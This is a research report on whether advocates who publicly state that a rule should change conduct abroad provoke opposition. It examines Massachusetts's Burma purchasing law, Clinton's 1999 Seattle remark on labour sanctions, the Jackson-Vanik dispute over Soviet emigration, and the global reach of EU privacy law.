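# Does publicizing an advocacy theory of change trigger backlash against the policy it seeks?

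## What the question means and how a case can answer it

People who campaign for a law often hope it will change conduct outside their own country, and some say so publicly. Saying so can win support, but it can also warn or anger the foreign companies and governments that the law would affect. The case for keeping quiet about this aim is stronger if the statement itself provokes opposition that the law would not have met anyway.

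In a hypothetical case, a parliament is considering a fire test for electric-scooter batteries. The bill does not mention foreign makers, but they supply nearly all the batteries sold in the country. Its sponsor tells a newspaper that the makers will not want to run two production lines, so they will redesign the battery for every market, and that their own governments will then copy the test. Within a month, the largest foreign maker hires lobbyists, its government complains of a disguised trade barrier, and the bill dies in committee. The sponsor's allies blame the interview, but the redesign would have cost the maker $40 million, which gave it a reason to hire lobbyists whatever the sponsor said.

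### Terms

A theory of change is an account of how advocates expect an action to lead, step by step, to the result they want. In the example, a domestic test is expected to lead to a single worldwide design, and then to copycat laws abroad. The interview also includes a stated foreign target, which is a public statement by a rule's advocates that they want it to constrain foreign governments or companies. The sponsor hopes for something like the Brussels effect, in which European Union rules spread abroad because companies or governments adopt them to keep access to the EU market. That does not require extraterritorial reach, which is the power of one jurisdiction's rule to bind conduct or companies outside its borders. The scooter test has no such reach because it applies only to scooters on sale at home.

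One real case is a law Massachusetts passed in June 1996 against buying from companies that did business in Burma (Myanmar), where a military junta had thrown out the results of an election. The consumer group Public Citizen explains the reasoning behind such laws in *Trade With Burma*: Burma's democracy movement wanted to starve the junta of money, and losing public contracts would give corporations an incentive to leave. *National Foreign Trade Council v. Natsios* (1999), an opinion on the law by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how it worked. Officials kept a list of companies with business in Burma, and in most cases a listed company could win a contract only by bidding about ten percent below every unlisted rival. Massachusetts bought more than $2 billion of goods and services a year, so many firms had reason to weigh its contracts against their business in Burma.

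Disclosure means that advocates themselves publish their aims, their tactics, how they expect those tactics to work, or who funds them. When a journalist, an opponent or a court makes the same information public, that is exposure.

Political scientists use the word backlash in several senses. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, applies it to any widely noticed resistance to a change, or attempted change, in policy. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require three things: a wish to return to an earlier social condition, extraordinary goals and tactics, and entry into mainstream public debate. A battery maker that quietly lobbies against a new test would meet none of these conditions. Mansbridge and Shames (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, limit the term to acts of coercive power and exclude persuasion. None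 of these definitions depends on whether the advocates' own words caused the resistance, which is the central issue here. This report therefore uses backlash to mean counter-mobilization, or a turn in public opinion, that the advocacy itself provoked. Counter-mobilization means organised action by governments, companies or campaign groups to block, weaken or reverse a rule, whatever prompted it.

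The difference is easy to miss in practice. In 2010 Iowa voters removed three judges over a ruling that had legalised same-sex marriage. *Elite Mobilization* (2019) used data on campaign contributions and on voters who skipped the judicial part of the ballot to study the vote. The pattern fitted a campaign led by organised opponents of gay rights, who already held their views before the ruling, better than a widespread change in public opinion. News outlets had treated the vote as a classic backlash.

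Politicization is the process by which parties or nations come to take opposing sides on a technical question. The Loop's *Development policy under fire* gives three signs of it: the issue gets more attention, opinion on it polarises, and its audience grows. Politicization can start with an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure about which side followers should take. It need not hurt the rule. De Wilde's review of research on the European Union lists the hardening of rival coalitions as one of politicization's functions, and the rule's supporters may be one of those coalitions.

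### How a statement could cause opposition

Publicizing a theory of change could alert the people who will bear the policy's costs. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* includes low-visibility taxes among the strategies for keeping opposing coalitions from forming, which makes sense only if people fight the costs they notice. A sponsor who announces that foreign firms will bear the burden gives up the advantage of low visibility, if the policy had it to begin with. Massachusetts required every bidder to disclose under oath any business it did with Burma, so a company that wanted state contracts would have learned about the policy anyway.

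A statement could also make a safety rule look like protectionism. Once the scooter sponsor has talked about disciplining foreign makers, the makers' government can argue that fire safety is a pretext. A similar trade dispute arose over Massachusetts's Burma law, a human rights measure, even though the state never contended that the law would bring it any economic benefit. According to the Department of Justice's *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council* brief, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization that the law broke an agreement on government procurement. The law also denied European and Japanese companies a fair chance at contracts, so the complaints are poor evidence that softer language would have prevented them.

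National pride is a third route to backlash, and it has the most theory behind it. Terman (2016), in *Backlash*, defines defiance as an increase in norm-breaking from a proud, shameless reaction against whoever is applying the pressure. Terman expects it when the target has weak ties to the critic, when the critic lacks credibility, and when the criticism denigrates the actor instead of the act. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, likewise expects anger and resistance when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local practices.

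In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman gives the example of Uganda's 2009 bill against homosexuality. Western governments condemned the bill, and Ugandans came to see it as a symbol of sovereignty. Politicians gained at home by championing it, although President Museveni apparently preferred something more moderate. Donors had also suspended aid, so Ugandans were reacting to a penalty as well as to criticism. Shaming a government for its conduct is also harsher than saying that a product rule will force foreign firms to adapt. Pride probably matters more when a statement names a government than when it names an industry.

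Finally, a statement could give opponents something to quote. The text of the Burma law contained no statement of purpose, but its sponsor, Representative Byron Rushing, said on the floor of the state House that the "identifiable goal" was free democratic elections in Burma. The Justice Department quoted those words in its brief against the law. The First Circuit quoted them too, and put the law's "design and intent" to affect a foreign country first among five factors that together made it an intrusion on federal power. The others were the state's buying power, the likelihood of imitation, the foreign protests and the divergence from federal policy. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to document because the quotation stays in the record, but the record cannot show whether the opponents would have acted without it.

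### How a statement could help

Stating an aim openly can recruit allies. When the Burma law passed, Governor Weld said he hoped other states and Congress would follow. Congress imposed its own sanctions three months later, and by 1999 at least nineteen municipal governments had similar purchasing laws, though some, including San Francisco's, predated the state's. Burma Campaign UK's *European Parliament gives unanimous support to American Burma Law* (1997) reports that the European Parliament voted in favour of the law, even though the European Union challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

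Publicizing the goal can make a threat credible. Pressure works best when the target believes that it will last until the target changes its conduct and will stop afterwards. The legislative history that Boston University (2023) compiled shows Rushing making this case to the House. Massachusetts had kept various sanctions on South Africa for twelve years with the declared goal of ending apartheid, and had dropped them all when change came. A sponsor who conceals the goal cannot make both points clear. Rushing's own law did so imperfectly, since it had no clause to end the sanctions if Burma did hold elections. Still, at least three companies left Burma and cited the law as a reason.

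Publicizing a plan can also prevent a later scandal. If a hidden plan is exposed, critics can accuse the group of concealment as well as object to the plan itself. Oxfam's *Could activists do better at resisting backlash* mentions Middle Eastern governments that dismiss women's-rights groups as puppets of foreign funders. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, lists journalism with a "conspiratorial" angle among the reactions to people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. It is harder to accuse a group of hidden motives when it has published its plans, though Ngo also points out that outsiders have trouble knowing how far to trust stated motives. How much disclosure helps here depends on how likely the plan was to be exposed anyway.

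### Words and costs

A rule that names a foreign target usually also costs that target money, so opposition may be a response to the cost rather than to the announced aim. Patashnik lists concentrated costs among the motives for counter-mobilization, and Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces backlash to policies that impose losses or overreach. None of these causes requires anyone to have announced an aim. Ngo adds that people often judge a policy by its effect on who holds power, "regardless of stated motivations". When American companies sued over the Burma law through their trade association, the National Foreign Trade Council, the state's list held 346 companies, 302 of them foreign. The listed companies were potential opponents, and Rushing's speech had not put any of them on the list.

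Factors other than cost also make it hard to tell whether publicity caused a backlash. Sometimes the foreign target is plain from the rule itself. The Massachusetts bill had Burma in its title, so companies could have guessed most of what Rushing said about its goal. Causation can also run backwards. Sponsors may speak more bluntly once a fight has started, and Terman argues that some regimes deliberately provoke foreign criticism because they benefit politically from defying it. The general level of conflict may differ between periods too. Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019, and found that backlash was largely confined to civil rights in the 1960s but had since spread to health, trade and immigration. Newspaper usage is a rough measure, but a recent American rule may meet organised resistance that an older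 one escaped, even if their sponsors said the same things.

Ideally, we would compare two identical, equally costly rules, one with a stated foreign target and one without. Survey experiments can make this comparison among members of the public, but we have only cases for the companies and governments that do most of the counter-mobilizing.

### Five questions for each case

1. **Who stated the aim, and when?** Words that came after the opposition had formed cannot have created it, and a sponsor's words carry more weight than a distant supporter's.
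2. **Did opposition exist before?** If the same people were already fighting the rule, the statement at most gave them more to work with.
3. **Did opponents cite the statement?** If they never mentioned it, an effect is harder to believe in. If they did, they may have been moved by it or may merely have found it useful.
4. **Did similar rules without such a statement meet the same opposition?** If they did, cost is the likelier cause. This is the nearest that history comes to the ideal comparison.
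5. **What became of the rule?** A rule can survive loud opposition, and a rule that fails may fail for other reasons.

The Burma law shows how one case can give different answers to different versions of the question. Rushing stated the goal on July 19, 1995, eleven months before the governor signed the bill. Some resistance arose inside the legislature. A memo from Boston University (2023) records doubts about the bill's constitutionality during the drafting, and in March 1996 the Senate minority leader, Brian Lees, objected to the aim, saying "We should not be setting foreign policy." The first complaint from a company in the legislative history came in September 1996, after the law had passed, when an Apple executive, George Scalise, protested against doing "State Department work at the state capital level." He also objected to the aim, and his company stood to lose sales to schools. The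 Justice Department used Rushing's words in its Supreme Court brief, but the trade association had already won in two lower courts by then, so the brief came too late to have started the fight.

Comparable laws suggest that lawsuits are mostly a response to the cost a law imposes, rather than to its foreign-policy aim. State "buy American" laws also disadvantage foreign suppliers, but they pass no judgment on any particular foreign government, and they were still challenged in court. Judges upheld Pennsylvania's and New Jersey's laws and struck down California's. Baltimore openly targeted South Africa when it made its pension funds sell their holdings in companies that did business there. Its ordinances were challenged too, and Maryland's highest court upheld them. The aim seems to have mattered more to who won than to whether anyone sued. The court that upheld Pennsylvania's law did so partly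 because the law gave officials no occasion to comment on foreign regimes. However, these examples include only laws that were challenged, so they can't show how many others were not.

The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Burma law on June 19, 2000, according to Cultural Survival's *Court Fails to Address Key Issue in Burma Law Defense*. The First Circuit had already ruled against the law on two grounds besides foreign-affairs power: it discriminated against foreign commerce, and it conflicted with the federal sanctions. Neither ground depended on Rushing's speech, and the law would probably have been struck down without the speech.

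## Trade: labour sanctions at Seattle in 1999 and Soviet emigration in 1974

Unlike Massachusetts's Burma law, a trade agreement needs the consent of the foreign governments it would bind. In 1974 and 1999, American officials were already pressing a demand on foreign governments when an American politician bluntly told the press what the demand had achieved or where it would lead. Both sets of talks then failed, and some of the people involved blamed the publicity.

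### What Clinton told the newspaper

At the end of November 1999, ministers from the 135 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of international trade, came to Seattle to launch a new round of negotiations. Members decide mostly by consensus, and roughly 80 percent of them were developing countries, according to *Seattle Ministerial* (Westin, 2000), a statement to the Senate from Congress's audit office.

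The formal American request on labour was modest. In a proposal that the WTO (1999) circulated on November 1, the United States asked for a working group to study six topics, including exploitative child labour and the link between trade and core labour standards, which are basic workers' rights such as the freedom to form a union. The group would write a report for the next ministerial conference, about two years later. The proposal did not mention sanctions, and the only trade measures it suggested studying were "positive trade policy incentives", meaning rewards for good conduct.

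On the afternoon of November 30, a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* reporter asked President Clinton in a telephone interview about trade sanctions against countries that violate core labour standards. Clinton said the working group would first develop the standards, which would then go into every trade agreement (White House, *Remarks by the President in Telephone Interview with Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, 1999). Ultimately, he said, he wanted "a system in which sanctions would come" whenever a country broke any part of an agreement.

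He then raised the main objection himself, saying that leaders of developing countries believed the American labour movement wanted to keep them poor by keeping their goods out of the American market. When the reporter asked whether they were right, Clinton said he did not think so, but conceded that "it certainly could be used that way."

Clinton had domestic political reasons to talk like this. Faux (2000), in *What next for the WTO?*, recounts that in October the White House had persuaded John Sweeney, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, to support a new trade round if it included the working group. Three weeks later Clinton announced a deal to bring China into the WTO, which Sweeney called "disgusting". With an election year approaching, the administration began to promote the working group. Faux, who ran a think tank sympathetic to the unions, adds that the world's independent trade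 unions already saw the group as a first step towards enforceable rules, so Clinton was publicizing a theory of change that its supporters had held for some time.

### Three days of reaction

The White House released the transcript on Wednesday, December 1. TIME's *Counting the Cost of Seattle for Bill and Al* reports that developing countries' delegations were stubbornly resisting within hours of the interview's publication. The article gets the newspaper's name wrong, so its timing may be imprecise too. However, Nguyen (1999), a conference participant, also dates the anger to Wednesday in the memo *WTO Failure in Seattle and the Implications for Future Negotiations* and calls the remark a "bombshell".

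At 3:05 that afternoon Clinton spoke to the ministers over lunch. In *Remarks at a World Trade Organization Luncheon in Seattle* (Clinton 1999), he asked for the working group but did not mention sanctions. He admitted again that protectionists in rich countries could abuse some kinds of labour rule, and said the answer was to write rules that prevented this. Tully (1999), in *Many WTO Ministers Resist Linking Trade, Labor Practices*, described the applause as tepid. Raghavan (1999), in a hostile report, *Clinton Uses Demonstrations to Push Labour Standards*, judged from conversations with ministers from developing countries that Clinton "won no ground".

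An hour later the US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, who was also chairing the conference, described the proposal to reporters as "explicitly a non-negotiating, analytic working group" (White House, *Press Briefing by United States Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky*, 1999). She also denied that the American position had softened.

The most prominent public objection came from Supachai Panitchpakdi, Thailand's commerce minister, who was due to become head of the WTO in 2002. PBS NewsHour's *Agendas Clash As Trade Talks Begin* (December 2, 1999) quotes his response to the interview. He said that linking trade sanctions to labour rights would be "really ultimately highly detrimental" and that Clinton's stance could cause some ministers to walk away from any agreement on a new round. He also warned that it could split the WTO, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Clinton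 interview sparks warnings of WTO split* (1999).

At Thursday's briefing a reporter asked Barshefsky whether the comments had put her into damage control. She said "No" and argued that feelings on the subject had been running high since about 1993. In USINFO's *Press Briefing* (1999), Gene Sperling, Clinton's economic adviser, said he had already answered the question several times that day. Without using the word "sanctions", he said that the working group was America's "sole focus" and that the president had only meant that progress on "accountability" would have to follow at some point.

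On Friday an Indian official told Reuters that India was "totally opposed" to the American and European plans for study groups on labour, PBS NewsHour reported. The conference ended that night without starting a new round of trade talks or setting up a working group on labour.

Two of the five questions for each case therefore have clear answers. The sponsor was a president, the most senior a proposal can have, and at least one leading opponent named him when reacting to his words. Nobody in these accounts put much emphasis on Clinton's concession that the plan could serve protectionists, although it seems useful to opponents. Supachai objected to the sanctions.

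### Opposition before the interview

The United States had been asking for a group like this since November 1987, first at the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. GATT's *Communication from the United States Concerning the Relationship of Internationally-Recognized Labour Standards* (1990) records that many consultations since 1987 had produced no consensus.

It tried again at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in 1996, and the other ministers refused. The WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996) named the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, as the competent body for labour standards and rejected the use of such standards for protectionism. In *Concluding remarks by H.E. Mr. Yeo Cheow Tong*, the conference's chairman, Yeo (1996), assured worried delegations that the text did not authorise new work on the subject.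 Westin found in interviews after Seattle that many developing countries thought this had settled the matter.

Developing countries rejected the idea again on November 18, 1999, twelve days before Clinton spoke to the newspaper. Raghavan (1999), in *US, EC Labour Rights Proposals Spurned in Green Room*, reported from Geneva that all the developing countries in a small consultation had rejected the American proposal. Pakistan reportedly warned that bringing labour into the WTO, even indirectly, would wreck both the Seattle meeting and the organisation.

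The European Union had its own proposal at the same meeting, a joint forum of the WTO and the ILO, which Barshefsky described as just as analytic as the American one. The developing countries rejected that too, and India was still rejecting both proposals on the last day at Seattle. European officials had not given an interview about sanctions. No such interview preceded the refusals of 1996 and November 1999 either, so most of the opposition would have existed whatever Clinton had said.

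The interview probably did have a smaller effect, ending the United States' chance of getting a working group. According to Faux, American delegates had been assuring other governments that they did not intend to seek sanctions. When the president said otherwise, ministers from Egypt, India and Mexico protested, and the "already slim" chance disappeared. The *Post-Intelligencer* reached a similar conclusion in its report of the collapse, republished by the farm-policy institute IATP as *WTO summit ends in failure* (1999). It reported that the remark irritated developing nations and that Clinton's labour agenda failed.

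Even this may overstate the damage, since bargaining over labour continued. A reporter at Thursday's briefing asked about a Japanese text on core labour standards from that morning. Nguyen mentions that people speculated on Friday that Clinton would offer Japan some flexibility on anti-dumping rules, which let countries tax imports sold below cost, in return for its support on labour. But Japan's support would not have been enough for a consensus.

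### Why the whole conference failed

Some critics blamed the interview for much more than the loss of the working group. In *An Absence of Leadership*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Froning (1999) argued that Clinton "ruined any chance of an agreement" before he arrived. On this view, the remark convinced developing countries that American promises of free trade were worthless, and they stopped cooperating on everything else.

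The course of the negotiations does not support this. Westin's team attended the conference, interviewed American, foreign and WTO officials from 14 countries, and concluded that no single factor explained the failure. The United States wanted a narrow round centred on agriculture and services, while the European Union and Japan wanted a broad one that also covered investment and competition policy. Developing countries wanted to revisit the obligations they had accepted in 1994, and the United States refused. It was also nearly alone in refusing to reopen the anti-dumping rules. Some officials from developing countries told Westin that Clinton's remarks had been counterproductive, but the testimony devotes one sentence to this and many pages to other problems.

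Agriculture took up most of the last day, Friday. A group of 20 to 30 delegations, known as the green room after its traditional meeting place in Geneva, discussed it from morning until mid-afternoon. According to Nguyen, they came close to agreement. The Americans had become more flexible about their demand that export subsidies be eliminated, and the Europeans seemed ready to accept "substantial reductions". But France was worried, and the Europeans then asked for weaker wording and would not move further.

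Meanwhile, the delegations outside the room were furious. In PBS NewsHour's *Delegates Reflect After WTO Talks Break Down* (1999), an Egyptian negotiator, Munir Zahran, complained of being treated "like animals". African governments complained in a joint statement of being "marginalized and generally excluded", and Latin American and Caribbean governments announced they would not join a consensus until the procedures changed. These statements are the best available evidence of why so many developing countries were ready to block a deal, and the passages reporters quoted were about procedure, not labour.

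The protests also played a part. Tens of thousands of demonstrators blocked the opening ceremony on Tuesday, and delegates told the *Post-Intelligencer* that the disorder had set them back two days. A retired chief WTO spokesman, writing for the Wilson Center in 2024, considers the protests overrated and says the talks failed mainly because of gridlock over substance. Members had put forward 802 proposals before the conference and approved none. His essay criticises the American push on labour and Barshefsky's double role as chair and head of the US delegation, but does not mention the interview.

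The labour issue could have mattered more than this suggests. In AFP's *WTO flop*, the trade expert Claude Barfield cited reports that the Americans ended the talks while European negotiators were willing to continue through the night. He thought Washington preferred no agreement to one that showed a defeat on labour. If he was right, the interview had made that defeat more damaging by raising the unions' hopes. But the same unions had wanted the working group before the interview, and a senior official told Nguyen that the police and the convention centre had refused to give the negotiators more time.

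### Labour clauses after Seattle

The WTO has never adopted a labour clause. When its members launched a round at Doha in 2001, they only reaffirmed the Singapore text. The United States got much of what Clinton had described through its own trade agreements instead. In October 2000 it signed an agreement with Jordan that put labour obligations in the main text, under the same dispute procedure as the commercial terms, although the two governments later exchanged letters that all but ruled out sanctions. The agreement with Peru, which Congress approved in 2007, made labour violations subject to the same penalties as other breaches. In the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020, Mexico accepted a procedure for penalising the exports of individual factories that deny workers the right to organise.

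These governments knowingly accepted the sanctions, which were in the documents they signed, in return for access to the American market. At Seattle the United States asked roughly a hundred poorer countries to risk their main advantage, cheap labour, and offered little that they wanted. Faux drew the same lesson at the time and suggested offering long-term aid and debt relief in exchange for enforceable standards. The bilateral deals show that a government can announce this aim and still achieve it if it has enough to offer. They are not a fair test of the interview's effect, because countries that would not accept a labour clause never signed a deal.

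### Jackson's announcement

The earlier dispute began in August 1972, when the Soviet government started to charge educated emigrants, most of them Jews bound for Israel, an exit tax that could exceed several years' pay. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States, in which the Nixon administration promised to seek most-favoured-nation status for Soviet goods, the ordinary tariff rates that most countries paid. This required an act of Congress. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed withholding the lower tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. Representative Charles Vanik sponsored the measure in the House.

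Jackson made this demand openly from the start, but the Soviet government's answer stayed private. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spent much of 1974 finding out what Soviet leaders would do about emigration and then negotiating with Jackson over how to put it in writing. The preface to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI, Soviet Union* describes Kissinger as unaccustomed to dealing with Congress but now forced to do so. Jackson kept asking for more detail. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told President Ford that the senator wanted a more specific list of what Soviet officials must stop doing, such as using the need for parental consent to hold people back. The two men also quarrelled over the form of the letters and over whether Congress or the president would judge Soviet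 compliance, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Rift Healed Between Kissinger Senators on Trade Emigration*.

On October 18, 1974, Jackson published an exchange of letters with Kissinger. Kissinger's letter set out the assurances but gave no number. In his reply, which the White House released, Jackson called 60,000 visas a year "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and said the president proposed to use the same benchmark. The figure left out groups whose departure the Soviet government was discussing with other European countries. Even so, it was nearly double the number of Jews who had left in 1973, the highest annual total until then.

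Jackson told reporters that the figure was "not a quota". He expected the real number to be higher, because more than 130,000 people were already waiting and the agreement called for emigration to rise with applications, according to JTA's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*. Three days later the White House tried to disavow the figure. Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, said in a statement that Kissinger's letter contained every assurance the Soviet Union had given (reproduced in the notes to Sonnenfeldt's *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*). JTA's *Ford Stresses That the USSR Has Not Pledged* reports that Jackson responded by repeating the figure.

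Jackson probably did not invent the 60,000 figure. JTA's *Report Israel Was Told 60000 Soviet Jews Would Leave Annually* cites an unnamed source who said that Kissinger had given the Israeli government the same number on a recent visit. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but if the account is true, the administration was using the figure in private while denying in public that anyone had promised it.

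### The Soviet withdrawal

Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter in Moscow on October 26, eight days after Jackson's announcement. He wrote that the published letters created a "distorted impression" of the Soviet position, that his government had given no assurances, and that it expected the United States to lift its trade restrictions unconditionally. JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reports that the American public did not learn of this until December 18, when the official Soviet news agency Tass published the letter. Two days later, Congress passed the trade bill, which included the Jackson-Vanik amendment and let the president waive the restrictions if he had assurances on emigration.

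On January 14, 1975, the US government announced that the Soviet Union "cannot accept a trading relationship" on the terms of the new law, and the 1972 trade agreement never took effect. *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States* (1975) contains the exchange of letters and the announcement.

Gromyko's letter is good evidence that the publicity angered the Soviet leadership, because he wrote it within days and complained specifically about what Jackson had published. But it is harder to blame the publicity for the final break, because the Soviet government kept the letter private for more than seven weeks and left the deal alone while Congress was still writing the law. If it had considered the announcement intolerable, it could have withdrawn in October.

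In the same weeks, Congress adopted a limit sponsored by Senator Adlai Stevenson III, which capped new Export-Import Bank credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years and tightly restricted loans for energy projects. The Soviet Union mostly sold raw materials, on which American tariffs were often low anyway, so most-favoured-nation status was worth less to it than cheap loans. Soviet planners had hoped to borrow far more than $300 million to develop Siberian gas, so under the limit even full compliance on emigration would bring in little money. The Soviet government had also agreed in 1972 to pay $722 million for wartime American supplies, with most of the payments due only if it got the lower tariffs.

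The credit limit explains the date of the repudiation better than Jackson's announcement does, but it cannot explain Gromyko's letter. Most likely, Jackson's announcement made the bargain humiliating for Moscow, and the Stevenson limit then made it hardly worth having. The amendment itself would have irritated Moscow even if Jackson had never mentioned 60,000, because it wrote a condition about Soviet domestic policy into American law.

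### Quiet and public diplomacy

Kissinger blamed the public campaign. He thought the Soviet leaders would let people go as a favour, as part of better relations with the United States, as long as nobody made them admit to a bargain. He pointed out that emigration had risen from a few hundred people in 1968 to about 35,000 in 1973, while Nixon's officials were raising the subject privately. The table gives approximate numbers of Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union.

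| Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 13,000 |
| 1972 | 32,000 |
| 1973 | 35,000 |
| 1974 | 21,000 |
| 1975 | 13,000 |
| 1976 | 14,000 |
| 1977 | 17,000 |
| 1978 | 29,000 |
| 1979 | 51,000 |
| 1980 | 21,000 |

Much of the fall in emigration after 1973 came too early to support Kissinger's argument. Emigration dropped by about 14,000 in 1974, but Jackson did not make his announcement until mid-October. Even if nobody had left in the last ten weeks of the year, that would account for only about 7,000 of the drop. The announcement and the repudiation may well have contributed to the further fall in 1975. But emigration then climbed to a new record in 1979, with the amendment still in force, while the two governments were finishing an arms treaty and the Soviet Union again hoped for better trade terms. It fell again after the invasion of Afghanistan. Emigration seems to have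 followed the general state of relations between the two countries more closely than it followed any one statement.

Jackson's supporters interpreted the same years differently. The increase in emigration up to 1973 overlapped with his public campaign, and in the spring of 1973 the Soviet government stopped collecting the exit tax while Congress was considering his amendment. Private diplomacy had not achieved that before the amendment existed. His supporters also distrusted promises that nobody could check, and a benchmark let Congress judge whether the Soviet government was keeping its word. Gromyko's denial that he had given any assurances suggests that their distrust was reasonable.

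Secrecy also did harm in this case. When Kissinger testified to the Senate Finance Committee on December 3, he already had Gromyko's letter but did not reveal it, though he did warn the senators that the Soviet government would repudiate any claim that a formal agreement existed. JTA's *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson* reports that after Tass published the letter, the State Department stood by Kissinger's account of the assurances, but one Jewish leader, Eugene Gold, demanded "unshakable proof" that they existed and questioned how Kissinger could have testified as he did. The Soviets had chosen when to expose the letter, and Kissinger was left to explain both his silence and their denial.

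### When the other side already knows

The foreign governments learned little about American aims from either announcement. Ministers from poor countries had suspected for years that a study group would lead to sanctions, and Soviet leaders had known Jackson's terms since 1972. The publicity mattered because both deals depended on some vagueness. A trade minister could have described the working group at home as harmless research, and Soviet officials could have issued more visas as if they had chosen to. Once the president had mentioned sanctions and Jackson had mentioned 60,000 visas, going along would look like giving in. Backlash through national pride works much like this, although the Soviet government's seven weeks of patience suggest that it would have accepted some embarrassment for enough money.

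The effect also depends on what the speaker publicizes. Jackson's open demand in 1972 and 1973 did not stop the Soviet government from dropping the exit tax, and may have helped. The trouble came in October 1974, when he announced a concession on the Soviet government's behalf, including a number it had not agreed to publish. Clinton spoke only about his own plans, but he contradicted what his negotiators had been telling everyone else. A government that can act alone, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports, does not need the target to sign anything, so it does not need to let the target save face. When a government does need a signature, these cases suggest that an open demand does less damage than publicly claiming the other side has already yielded, or publicly contradicting what that side has heard in private.

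## Privacy: European data rules that bind American companies

The Soviet Union could end its bargain with Jackson by backing out, but American technology companies cannot veto European privacy law. It applies to them once they seek European users, whether or not the US government approves. European officials have also become more open about wanting their rules to become a world standard. American opposition has grown too, but over the same years the rules have become more expensive for American companies.

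### How the rules reach abroad

The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive put pressure on other countries by restricting their access to European data. Companies could generally send personal data out of the EU only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could decide which countries qualified. The United States had no general privacy law, so American companies with European customers risked losing the right to keep those customers' records in the United States. In 2000 the two sides agreed on Safe Harbor, under which individual companies promised to follow European-style principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that scheme in 2015 and its successor in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could access the data. A third scheme has operated since 2023.

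The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, kept the adequacy test and extended EU data law directly to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A shop in Ohio that sells a jacket to a French tourist is not covered, but one that advertises in euros and ships to Lyon probably is.

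The GDPR also increased the penalties. Under the directive, each country set its own, and they were mostly small. Regulators can now fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, calls the effect de facto when companies apply European rules everywhere and de jure when governments copy those rules into their own law.

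Bradford lists five conditions. The regulating power needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. Its targets must be inelastic, meaning that they cannot avoid the rules by moving their business elsewhere. Their conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that treating one market differently is impossible or costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

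Privacy law meets the fourth condition well, because a social network cannot replace lost European users by moving its service to another continent. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that Meta earns 22 percent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 percent. Privacy law meets the non-divisibility condition less well. Several of the largest technology firms follow at least parts of the GDPR worldwide, but at the time of the report, Meta offered subscription versions of Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising only in Europe.

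None of these conditions requires lawmakers to say they want influence abroad. European lawmakers could talk only about protecting Europeans and still change what companies do in Ohio. Openly seeking influence might help the de jure form a little by drawing other legislatures' attention to the model, but the de facto form depends on costs that companies can work out for themselves.

### What European officials said they wanted

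Under its first article, the GDPR is meant to protect people whose data others process and to let data move freely within the EU. The article does not mention changing other countries' laws. There was also a domestic reason to cover foreign companies, since a law that stopped at the EU's borders would have left Europeans unprotected against many of the companies that held most of their data.

The ambition to lead the world was nonetheless public from the start. On January 22, 2012, three days before the Commission published its proposed law, Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, gave a speech in Munich whose title included the words "Making Europe the Standard Setter for Modern Data Protection Rules". She also argued that a single law would save businesses money by replacing a patchwork of national ones. Setting a global standard was a further reason for the law alongside these domestic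 ones, and Reding did not present the law as a way to discipline the United States.

Officials became bolder about seeking to set global standards once the GDPR had spread. According to the Centre for European Reform, the Brussels effect began as a "happy side effect" of good laws and has increasingly become an explicit goal. When the Council, which represents EU governments, approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard". Crum calls the statement self-congratulatory. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* lists global standard-setting among the reasons for those two laws, which later became the US government's main complaint.

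Such boasts are milder than saying that a rule targets foreign companies. "Our rule should become the world's standard" implies that foreign companies will have to change, but it does not single them out or accuse them of anything.

### The lobbying of 2011 to 2013

American officials objected to the GDPR before Reding's Munich speech, so the speech cannot have caused that objection. The Commission's draft leaked in late 2011, and in December the US Department of Commerce circulated an informal note arguing that it would hinder trade and cooperation between regulators. The Commission had talked of promoting data protection principles internationally as early as 2010, but the draft itself gave the department plenty to object to.

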